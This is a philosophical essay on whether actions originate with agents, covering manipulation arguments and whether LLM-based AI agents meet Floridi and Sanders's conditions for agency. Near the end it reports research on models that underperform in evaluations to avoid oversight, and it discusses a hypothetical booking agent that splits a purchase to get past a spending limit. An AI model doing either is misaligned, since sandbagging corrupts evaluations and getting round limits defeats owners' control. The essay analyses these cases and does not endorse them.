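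Hartman's explanation of the argument's appeal is convincing. Step 2 looks even weaker if we ask only where an action starts, not what anyone deserves. Investigators who conclude that a fire started in a kitchen don't revise that conclusion when they learn who built the kitchen.

### Originating an act without originating oneself

Robert Kane accepts part of Strawson's demand. In *Libertarianism* (2009), he defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of one's own purposes. This requires *ultimate responsibility*. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. Suppose a woman returns a lost wallet because she is too honest to keep it. Her character is enough to explain the act, so she is ultimately responsible for it only if her own earlier voluntary choices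 helped to make her honest.

If character were also enough to explain each of those earlier choices, there would be another endless regress. Kane avoids this regress with self-forming actions like the businesswoman's choice. Such an action has no sufficient cause, so she need not already be responsible for anything earlier.

Strawson reads Kane as accepting that people must make themselves before they can be responsible for anything. Hartman calls this reading highly dubious, and Kane's wording supports Hartman. The businesswoman's ambition influences her choice without being sufficient for it, so Kane doesn't require her to have created her ambition. He thinks she can originate an act without having originated herself. But Strawson also raises the problem of luck familiar from van Inwagen's replays, which Kane's definition of ultimate responsibility doesn't help solve.

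C. A. Campbell defended a bolder version of the same idea. He held that a person can be ultimately responsible for an act even if she isn't responsible for her nature, and Strawson associates him with the view that the self can decide independently of its character. Strawson replies that such a self must also be a certain way. It will decide as it does because of how it is, or partly by chance, and it chose neither. This reply shows that the self didn't make itself, but Campbell never said that it did.

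A compatibilist will ask why a person must have helped to create the character that settles her choice if she doesn't have to create the character that influences it. Kane would answer that if her character settles what she does and came entirely from elsewhere, then the act came from elsewhere too. To see why someone might agree with him, suppose a builder wired a kitchen to catch fire on a particular night. The fire would break out in the kitchen, but people would say that the builder had started it.

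### Professor Plum and Ernie

*Manipulation arguments* apply this thought to people. Pereboom's version is about a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the conditions for free action that several compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, he approves of the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he is able to regulate his behaviour by moral ones. Pereboom describes four ways in which he might have come to do it:

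1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, a team of neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he will decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they never interfere with him afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
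4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible if the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that none of the differences between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. He thinks this is because, in every case, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision. Someone might object that in an ordinary world nobody is using Plum for a purpose. Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulation had come from a machine that formed by accident.

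Mele's *zygote argument* involves neither the button nor the programming. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and present state. She works out that if she assembles a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully and decide to do the thing that brings the event about. Diana makes the zygote and never intervenes again. If Ernie doesn't act freely, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe, then none of them act freely.

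Kristin Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, and that the deterministic laws are irrelevant. We can check this by adding some chance to Diana's universe, so that her zygote only makes it very likely that Ernie will do what she wants. He still had no say in how she made him, and many people who thought he was unfree will probably still think so. If Mickelson is right, the story supports the Basic Argument and isn't an argument against determinism in particular.

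### Accepting the case or finding a difference

Compatibilists can resist these arguments in two ways. They can take what Michael McKenna calls a *hard line* and deny that manipulation makes the agent unfree, or they can take a *soft line* and look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism.

McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, takes the hard line by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He starts with the ordinary deterministic world, where Plum grew up much as the rest of us did. Plum can feel remorse for killing White, or pride, and he resents some people and is grateful to others. An open-minded person who hasn't decided about determinism will regard it as unsettled whether he acted freely. McKenna concludes only that, if none of the differences between the cases matter, it must also be unsettled whether Plum acts freely after the neuroscientists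 press the button. He warns compatibilists against the soft line because an incompatibilist can usually change the story to remove whatever difference they find.

Fischer takes a similar line on Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines that John and Mary conceived Ernie in the usual way, with quite specific intentions about what he would do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for doing it. This is plausible, because if two men had the same bodies, upbringings and thoughts, it would be strange if their parents' intentions made one of them free and the other not. Diana also knew that her plan would work, but her knowledge doesn't change what goes on in Ernie when he decides.

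*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff 2025) is the most recent defence of the soft line. It concerns control that runs through another agent, and starts from a case Christopher Peacocke described in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads Peacocke's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. Peacocke's body then moves as he intends, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Like Davidson's climber, Peacocke has the right intention and makes the right movement, but the intention causes the movement in the wrong way.

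Buckareff argues that the same thing happens to Plum when the neuroscientists press their button. On his account, an exercise of agency is a process that the agent starts and guides to its end. The powers involved must be causally integrated, meaning that they belong to one system and serve its goals. An implant that replaced damaged tissue in Plum's brain and helped him decide would be part of Plum, but the neuroscientists are not, because they have a plan of their own and he doesn't know that they exist. Buckareff concludes that Plum doesn't really decide to kill White when they intervene, whereas in the ordinary deterministic world he does. Determinism is irrelevant, since the neuroscientists would still be in control if the button merely made his decision more likely.

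This is a good account of what is wrong in Pereboom's 2001 version of the story, where the neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. It fits less well the version in which they press a button before Plum begins to deliberate, since they needn't watch him or step in again. He then weighs his reasons himself, though more selfishly than he otherwise would have. Pereboom compares this to hearing that one's team has lost, which can make a person less generous for a while without stopping him from acting. Buckareff answers that nobody is steering the disappointed fan towards a particular decision. That is true, but the difference is in what the neuroscientists want, and Plum's deliberation after the button is pressed seems to be his in the same way that the fan's is.

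Buckareff leaves open what to say about the programmed Plum, the trained Plum and Ernie. Robyn Repko Waller and others have suggested that Ernie differs from ordinary people because he is carrying out Diana's plan, and Buckareff finds this promising. But Diana made one zygote and then left Ernie alone, so she isn't guiding him in the sense that Frankfurt's driver guides his car. Fischer's reply seems better.

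Pereboom meant his cases to preserve Plum's agency and to cast doubt only on his responsibility. If the argument succeeds, it shows only that an action can start with a person in the weak sense without that person deserving blame for it. The killing could still have started with Plum in that sense.

### What the Analytical Engine can originate

The same dispute over machines predates the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

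Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Against one version of her objection, that machines never do anything really new, he asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Against another, that machines never surprise us, he said that they often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behavior carelessly. He thought philosophers overlooked this because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Turing also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out a machine that learns. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected its teacher to often have little idea what was going on inside it.

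Turing's remark about teaching is his best reply. It shows that Lovelace's reason for denying that machines originate anything would apply to people too, though it doesn't show that machines do originate anything. His point about surprise is weaker, since a restaurant bill can also surprise someone who added it up carelessly.

Misselhorn uses a chess program to make a more careful argument of the same kind. To the objection that the programmers decide what the program does, she replies that they could not have chosen its moves, because it plays far better than they do. They would have no chance against a world champion, and once the program is running they can neither predict nor control what it will play. She concedes that this is an epistemic point, about what the programmers know, because the software determines every move. But she adds that humans in a deterministic world would be in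 the same position, since the laws of nature would fix what they did and nobody could at present predict or control it.

Being unpredictable probably has little to do with originating anything. The designer of a pocket calculator doesn't know the product of two twelve-digit numbers until the calculator displays it, but nobody thinks the calculator originates the product. Predictable behaviour can also originate with an agent, as when a man chooses the same breakfast every day for twenty years.

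Whether an agent is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. Suppose someone installs a second copy of a deterministic chess program, gives it the same position and runs it a minute ahead of the first. She will know each of the first program's moves before it makes them. If those moves were the first program's own when nobody could predict them, they must still be its own now, because the program hasn't changed.

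Misselhorn's example supports a better argument, based on what the programmers did rather than what they knew. Many chess programs take their first moves from an opening book, a stored list that people compiled, and work out later moves by searching through possible continuations. When such a program plays a move from the book, it repeats a choice that people made. When it sacrifices a bishop on move 30, it is pursuing the aim of winning that its programmers gave it, but nobody chose that move for that position. To explain the sacrifice, we have to mention what the program registered on the board and how it compared the alternatives.

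In comparing the chess program with people in a deterministic world, Misselhorn overlooks that nobody programmed those people. The program is more like Ernie, whom someone made for a purpose. But Diana chose Ernie's constitution because it would lead to one particular act, while the programmers had no particular move in mind. A compatibilist who thinks Ernie's act is his own has no reason to deny that the bishop sacrifice is the program's own merely because somebody designed the program. A compatibilist who thinks Diana's plan prevents the act from being Ernie's own can't apply that reasoning to the program, since no one planned the sacrifice.

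### A robot's engineered past

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every ability a responsible agent needs might not be autonomous, because of how it came to have those abilities. People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and engineers promise to add it to later models. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot could have all the necessary abilities, including the ability to reflect critically on its values.

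They rely on a theory that Mele presented in 1995. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has come to value many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and would defend her way of life just as well if she thought it over. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

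On Mele's theory, someone holds a value authentically only if it isn't *compelled*. A value is compelled, roughly, if she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange this herself. He applies this even to a being that a devil creates with such values, although the being had no earlier values to override. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this being, because engineers give them basic goals that they can't shed. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later doubts what he is doing and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we can even imagine a factory robot that gets bored and takes up mathematics.

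The case of Beth is persuasive, but that may be because the brainwashers destroyed values she had spent years developing, whereas a new robot has lost nothing. And if having basic values that it didn't choose and can't shed is enough to undermine a being's autonomy, the same is true of human babies, who start life wanting food and avoiding pain, and most of whom will never be able to stop. Hakli and Mäkelä say that autonomy is undermined by the kind of process that gave an agent its values, not merely by the fact that they came from outside. But they also accept that the source of compulsion doesn't have to be an agent, so they can't say that evolution is harmless because it has no intentions.

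They could point out that the mercenary was able to give up nearly everything his father taught him, while the robot is stuck with what its engineers chose. This real difference concerns what the robot can do now, not its history. It is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported, because a robot that can't question its most important goals doesn't fully have that ability.

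Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's history. But Mele's condition is negative, since it only rules out certain histories. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer favours a positive condition, in keeping with his earlier view that people make the mechanisms behind their actions their own by taking responsibility for them. A positive condition could be easier for robots to meet, because something that happened after they were built might satisfy it.

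Learning is the most obvious way a robot might come to have goals of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a robot can learn to behave in ways its designers could not have predicted, but they deny that this makes its goals its own. They argue that a robot with no goals would do nothing and have no reason to learn. Someone therefore has to give it at least one goal to begin with, such as a reward function (a rule that scores its actions), and that goal then shapes everything it learns.

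Suppose engineers reward a household robot for clean floors, and it discovers that the hall stays cleaner if it shuts the back door at night. Nobody gave it the aim of shutting the door. Hakli and Mäkelä are right that it has this aim only because its engineers chose to reward clean floors, but a child's later aims also depend on wants she was born with. Engineers also often stop training a robot before they put it to work, and from then on it may receive no rewards. The reward function then helps explain how the robot got its aims, as praise does for a child, but it isn't necessarily a goal the robot still has. The robot may be unable to shed what it learned, but that would have to be shown separately.

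Learning doesn't free an agent from outside influence, as Pereboom's example of the trained Plum shows, but it sometimes reduces how much of a particular act somebody else chose in advance. It doesn't when a burglar secretly rewards the same robot until it unlocks the back door at two every morning. The robot learned to unlock the door just as it learned to shut it. On the weak reading, both movements start with the robot, because it steers its own arm to the bolt each time. But the robot came up with shutting the door itself, while unlocking it was the burglar's idea.

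## Whether today's AI agents meet the weak criterion

Many AI systems already find their own means to an end that somebody else chose, as the household robot did when it learned to shut the back door. Most of them use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems start their own actions even in the weak sense. They disagree partly about what the systems can do, but mostly about what the weak sense requires.

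### Floridi and Sanders's three conditions

The usual starting point is still the set of conditions that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004):

1. Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

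An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it turns the heating on when the room cools, but it is neither autonomous nor adaptable. A thermostat with a timer is also autonomous. If it also learns when the family gets up and starts heating the house earlier, it meets all three conditions. The threshold is therefore low, but it still excludes some things. Floridi points out in *The Ethics of Information* (2013) that if having effects on one's surroundings were enough, nothing would distinguish a person from an earthquake.

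Whether something meets the conditions depends on the *level of abstraction* at which we describe it. A level is a set of observables, features that someone has decided to record, each with its range of possible values (Floridi and Sanders, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, 2004). A driver needs to know only whether a traffic light is red, amber or green, but the engineer who builds it needs the wavelengths. A rock is interactive if we measure its temperature for a day and a night, because it absorbs heat from the sun and later gives it off, but not if we watch it for ten seconds from ten metres away.

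Floridi and Sanders' most relevant example is a program that learns. A customer who can't read its code sees it respond to its surroundings, do things without a stimulus and change how it responds, so at the customer's level it is an agent. Someone who reads the code sees the program following rules, and they conclude that at this level it isn't adaptable, and so isn't an agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, gives more weight to the designer's view. A designer can see whether a program can modify the table that controls it. The reply argues that if the table is unmodifiable, the program differs from a human being and isn't a moral agent.

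As with Abel and colleagues' frames of reference, the verdict can reasonably depend on the level, provided people say which level they are using. But the verdict on the learning program seems wrong even at the level of the code. The program has a fixed learning rule that keeps changing a large set of numbers, and those numbers determine how it responds. Someone who can see the rule and the numbers has better evidence than the customer that the program adapts. If a fixed learning rule disqualified the program, discovering how nerve cells strengthen their connections would disqualify people too.

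The choice of level can also make the conditions too easy to meet. Floridi and Sanders say that a pendulum appears autonomous if we leave gravity and air resistance out of the description, because it then swings with no stimulus. They add that it becomes adaptive if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also notice the whistling sound it makes. The pendulum would then seem to meet all three conditions, although it regulates nothing. The conditions don't include a rule for choosing a level. But on the weak reading, an action has to be under the agent's control, so we need a level that shows what a system does when something gets in its way.

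Adaptability is the hardest of the three conditions to judge for a language model. The model's *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training, usually stay fixed once people start using it, so it doesn't adapt at that level. But the text it receives can change how it responds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, imagine a model that has no information about multiplication. Someone tells it that to multiply A by B, it should add A to itself B times, and from then on it does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes this *contextual* adaptation from *parametric* adaptation, which changes the connection between a system's states and its actions.

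If we count the text in a model's context as part of its state, the model can adapt. Floridi allows for this when he says that adaptability may follow from the other two conditions if a system stores its rules as part of its state. The adaptation lasts only as long as the text does, so a model that learns to multiply in one conversation has to learn again in a new conversation without that text.

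### Five verdicts on the same systems

Philosophers have reached very different conclusions about language models and the systems built around them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a checklist for free will and argues that an AI system could meet it. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses nearly the same checklist and concludes that some systems already have what he calls functional free will. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that language models are not agents yet. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium.

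| | What it takes | Can the goals come from a designer? | Verdict on current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Intentional agency, alternative possibilities, causal control | Yes | Possible in principle, otherwise left open |
| Martela | The same three | Yes | Met by agents with memory and planning |
| Dung | Degrees of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality | Yes, but new goals count towards autonomy | Differs from system to system |
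| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Things have to be up to the system, given its own history | At first, but it has to develop others | Not yet, except perhaps inside a simulation |
| Formosa and colleagues | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability in pursuit of its own objectives | No | Not met |

The third column explains most of the disagreement. List says that free will doesn't require control over everything that shaped one's preferences, since nobody has such control. Martela seems to agree. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as saying that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct AI how to behave. He doesn't treat this as a reason to deny that AI has free will.

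List's *intentional agency* is the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. To test whether a system has it, he asks whether we need to mention such states to explain what the system does. He takes this method from Daniel Dennett but treats the success of such an explanation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as what agency consists in.

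*Causal control* means that the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Suppose an AI agent has to book the cheapest train to a meeting, and it skips the first train on the list and books one further down. According to List's definition, its goal of saving money controls the booking if the agent would not have booked that train without the goal, and with the goal would still have booked it in similar circumstances, for example if the list had been in a different order.

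The second of these is a demanding test for a language model. List discusses the objection that such models give inconsistent answers when someone rephrases a question, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. The same inconsistency would count against causal control. If the booking depended on how the railway company worded its timetable, the goal of saving money would not control it. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether these models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that some models' internal representations of places and dates change little with the wording of the prompt.

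On List's view, a deterministic program could meet his remaining condition, *alternative possibilities*. He argues that we presuppose options whenever we explain behaviour by an agent's goals. An economist who explains why a shopper chose one basket of goods, for example, assumes that she could have chosen another. List holds that these alternatives exist at the level at which we describe something as an agent, even if lower-level physical details settle what will happen.

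An example from Floridi and Sanders shows why an incompatibilist will not be satisfied. They imagine someone who can see a chessboard only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other. This observer can't tell a bishop's move from a rook's move along a rank, and whether a move captures a piece seems undetermined. Nobody would conclude from this that the game itself was open. List could answer that a description of an agent's options picks out what explains the agent's behaviour, so it isn't a limited view of the agent's circuits in the same way. That would not satisfy Steward, who requires that nothing at any level had fixed what the animal did. On the weak reading we don't need to decide between them, because control doesn't require an open future.

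Martela applied the conditions to two cases, an agent called Voyager that plays the computer game Minecraft and an imaginary military drone called Spitenik. The Debrief quotes him as saying that both seem to meet all three, and that we have to assume the latest AI agents have free will to understand and predict them. Because Spitenik is imaginary, it can illustrate the conditions but can't be evidence about existing machines. And if we need to mention a system's goals to predict its behavior, that directly supports only the first condition. For example, we might predict very well that an agent will book the cheapest train without knowing whether its goal would have the same effect if the timetable were different.

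Dung's account is more informative because it lets a system score high in one respect and low in another. A pocket calculator has no goal-directedness because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state, whereas a chess program has some. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. A language model that only produces text lacks it, because a person has to read the text and act on it. Planning concerns how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, though he leaves open whether a less sophisticated system could also act for reasons. He assumes that this doesn't require consciousness, but he calls that an open question too.

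A robot that chose its movements at random could run without an operator and push things over, so it would seem autonomous and efficacious. Dung denies that it would be an agent, because without a goal its independence would serve no purpose. This argument also gives the right result for the pendulum and is a good reason to add a goal requirement to Floridi and Sanders's three conditions.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil adopt Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be up to, though they take no position on determinism. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, its abilities, and what it has learned and done so far. The two accept that every agent starts with goals from a designer or evolution, but an agent also develops new ones from its own experience. For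 example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone then tries the stone on other objects. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier recommends that AI researchers use "agent" in this narrower way.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that, by this standard, a typical language model is only an instance of a type, because its behavior depends little on that particular system's history. They make a partial exception for 25 characters, each controlled by a language model, that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town. Each character started with a paragraph about its job, family and temperament, then stored its experiences and used them to make plans. These characters fit the definition inside the town, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew.

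Formosa and colleagues use Floridi and Sanders's conditions but interpret them much more strictly. Their model of an agent is a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance, and so only imitate the pursuit of goals. They add that language models can't learn from experience in real time.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's denial does not support this one, because the two rest on incompatible standards. They don't think single-celled organisms are agents in their sense, because such an organism's reactions seem to depend entirely on its kind and not on what it has learned as an individual. Their test would exclude the bacterium that Formosa and colleagues treat as a clear case of agency, yet the characters in the simulated town would pass it.

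The claim that goals must not come from a designer is also hard to defend as a condition on basic agency. A bacterium didn't choose to value survival either. If the difference is that a bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, the argument depends on self-maintenance, which earlier examples such as the hunger striker make doubtful as a condition on action. Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they can't critically revise. That may be a good reason to deny that the systems are fully autonomous. But a person raised this way still acts when she cooks a meal or crosses a street, so the comparison counts against the claim that the systems don't act at all.

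### Acting only when prompted

Dung mentions a simpler reason for doubt, which is that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, whereas an animal can become active by itself. If autonomy is the ability to change state without a stimulus, a language model that answers a question and stops doesn't seem to have it.

A user's prompt triggers a single reply, but on the weak reading an action can have an outside trigger as long as the agent controls what follows. A waiter who brings only what his customers order is still the one who carries the plates. The limited feedback within a single reply is a better reason to doubt that it is a full case of action. The model produces its reply piece by piece and can respond to what it has already written, but it gets no feedback on whether the reader misunderstood or whether the advice worked.

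Most systems that engineers now call AI agents differ in this respect because they run in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a task and a list of commands it can use. The model outputs a command, such as a web search. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for another command. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program stops it. Many systems also let the model write notes that it can read later, which gives these systems a history of their own.

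Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe an early system of this kind, Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023. Its users asked it to carry out a particular chemical reaction with the reagents available. It searched the web for the best conditions and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory. The users supplied the goal, and without their request it would have done nothing. But nobody told it what to search for, and the results affected what it did next. A system in a loop can thus detect that a step has failed and try another. This is close to what Frankfurt called guidance, the readiness to correct a movement.

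Whether the loop removes the need for prompting or only hides it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the model alone, something outside it starts every step, because a program has to call the model again each time. If the system includes the program and the notes, it can go on for hours without an outside stimulus. The second boundary seems more natural for an agent that keeps working on one task, since the model, the program and the notes all contribute to its corrections. We could draw a narrow boundary in animals too, and describe a sleeping animal's brain as waiting for signals from the rest of its body. Aristotle thought that no animal ever starts from complete rest.

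The loop isn't much evidence of agency either. A timer can restart a process as well as any program can, and adding a timer to a thermostat brings it no nearer to choosing anything. We should look instead at what the system does with its turns, which is easiest to see when nobody has given it a task.

### Eighteen runs without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes such an experiment with six of the leading models of the time. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Each cycle began with a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The model could store and search for notes, and it could message a human operator, who answered briefly but never wrote first. Its final response in each cycle was a private note to itself for the next one.

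In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the remaining seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Runs with a project | Runs with experiments on itself | Runs with philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
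| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The experiment resembles the one with the flies in the white drum. All six models received the same instructions, yet GPT-5 always started a project and Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy, so the differences must come mainly from the models themselves. Szeider thinks they probably reflect the text the models learned from and biases in their design. That is no objection on the weak reading, because an agent's habits can be its own even if they came from somewhere else.

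One of the o3 runs provides the best evidence of sustained control. The agent began by writing an outline and an analysis of how ants find routes by following scent trails. In the third to fifth cycles, it thought of adding a "negative" scent that would repel them. It turned this into an algorithm, worked out when the algorithm would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. In the last cycle, it went through the program step by step and found four mistakes. Nobody had asked for any of this, and each stage built on the one before. But the agent couldn't run the program, so it never found out whether its corrections worked.

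In one Gemini run, the agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability. When the cycle began, it instead read its stored description of itself. It then explained that it had felt a pull to return to its core identity before acting. Whether or not that explanation is accurate, the intention it had written down didn't control what it did. List's test for causal control therefore can't rely on a model's stated intentions.

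The design also makes "left alone" something of an exaggeration. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", existing in cycles and having memories, which may well have encouraged it to write about itself. The operator's answers also influenced the runs. In the Gemini run, the operator explained what the agent was for. In an Opus run, the operator challenged a comparison with a theorem in logic, after which the agent turned to scientific theories.

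Three runs per model are also very few, especially because Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness. We should expect similar runs with that setting, although Grok 4 had the same setting as GPT-5 and did something different every time. The experiment is good evidence that models have different tendencies in the same situation, but weaker evidence about how fixed those tendencies are.

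### Flexibility towards a given goal

Most AI agents do have a task, so the more practical question is how flexibly they pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate this from how capable they are. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards its given goal. Suppose a model can stack blocks, and can measure them accurately when that is its whole task. If it measures them carelessly when asked to build the highest possible tower, it has failed to use an ability it has. A model that can't measure at all may build an equally low tower while using all the ability it has.

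Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that each required several abilities at once, and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The weak reading doesn't require full goal-directedness, which people often lack too. But the result shows that we can't judge how well a system directs its abilities towards an end by testing those abilities separately.

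A model may also fall short because it is pursuing a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work on models that seem to underperform during evaluations to avoid modification or oversight. A model that did this would score low on goal-directedness towards the given goal while pursuing another goal very effectively. The paper also warns that success becomes weaker evidence about a system's goals as systems become more capable, because a system with different goals may behave helpfully as a means to them. To tell whether a different goal explains a shortfall, researchers have to examine what the model represents internally as well as what it does, or change what its actions lead to, as psychologists did when they made a rat's food worthless. Dung recommends both methods.

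This kind of flexibility concerns means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses the term *functional agency* for a system's autonomy in finding means to a goal that somebody has specified, and contrasts it with the stronger condition of a system generating its own goals. The degree of functional agency depends on how the system produces its actions, how it models their outcomes and how well it can adapt. A thermostat has none because it can't adapt when its actions begin to have different results. An object that achieves something purely by accident also has none.

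This distinction separates two claims in Formosa and colleagues' case. The first, that language models don't adapt dynamically to new contexts, is about means. It is hard to accept if, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report, such models can learn new tasks just from the text they receive. The Coscientist also used what it found on the web to decide how to carry out its reaction. The second claim, that the systems' goals come from people, is about ends, so showing that the systems are flexible would not answer it. But on the weak reading, autonomy in means is enough, provided that the system uses it to control what it does.

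### Obstacles and restrictions

None of the agents in Szeider's 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is weak evidence about other systems, since these agents could do little except write notes and send messages. But the three groups treated their limits differently. According to Szeider, the agents with projects treated them as obstacles to work around, and recorded errors to deal with later. Those that experimented on themselves sometimes disabled a tool to see what difference it made, and those that philosophised included tool failures in their theories.

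Finding one route closed and taking another to the same result is evidence of control, because it shows that a system's behaviour depends on what it was trying to achieve. Romeo does the same when he finds a way over the wall.

Some obstacles, however, are restrictions that somebody imposed on purpose. Suppose the agent that books trains may not spend more than £100 at a time, and it gets round this by buying a £150 ticket in two parts. Nobody intended that, but it is quite unlike a car's brakes failing, because the agent found a way to reach its goal. The limit was also a sign that somebody didn't want it to spend so much, which gave it a reason to stop and ask. The agent responded to the limit as an obstacle, but either missed this reason or gave it too little weight. Fischer and Ravizza would count that against its responsiveness to reasons, though not decisively, since people also get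 round restrictions they should have respected.

When several agents exchange information and work together on a task, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes, it is harder to say which system an action starts with. Each agent controls its own messages, but no single agent may control what the group does. A crowd can push down a fence that none of its members meant to push down, and we would not say that the crowd guided the fence's fall. But if the agents correct one another when the work goes off course, the group has some of the control that the weak reading requires. An investigator could test for this by checking whether, after one agent makes a mistake, the others change what they are doing to make up for it.

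## What the criterion settles about responsibility and moral status

Suppose the booking agent that bypassed its spending limit originated the purchase. Its owner might conclude that it acted, that it deserves blame for overspending, or even that she should consider its interests before switching it off. People often treat these as a single conclusion, but each needs its own argument.

A newborn matters morally for its own sake, though nobody can blame it for anything. A toddler who throws a cup is acting, but she doesn't yet have the moral concepts that would make her a moral agent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes moral agents, who can have duties to others, from *moral patients*, to whom others can have duties. A moral patient is a being with moral status.

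On the weak reading, the booking agent acted if it controlled what it did. Only someone like Steward would also ask whether the purchase was unsettled until the agent made it. Philosophers have wanted the strict reading most for conclusions about blame. Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame for actions settled by causes beyond her control, and that only agent causation could change this. Fischer requires only responsiveness to reasons and a suitable history. Moral status doesn't seem to require self-origination on any reading. A person's pain matters whether or not her actions have prior causes, and it would still matter if she were too paralysed to act. Self-origination is relevant only to philosophers who base moral status on agency, and they usually require desires as well.

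### Agents that nobody can blame

Misselhorn regards agency without responsibility as the central mark of AI systems. She thinks a machine can be a moral agent in a functional sense if it recognises which features of a situation are morally relevant, recognises them as such, and applies the right norm to them. She places such machines between two of Kant's characters, the merchant who is honest only because it is good for business and the person who is honest out of duty. Unlike the merchant, the machine responds to moral considerations, but it has no will or inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. She thinks it isn't responsible for what it does because it lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have mental states that are about something).

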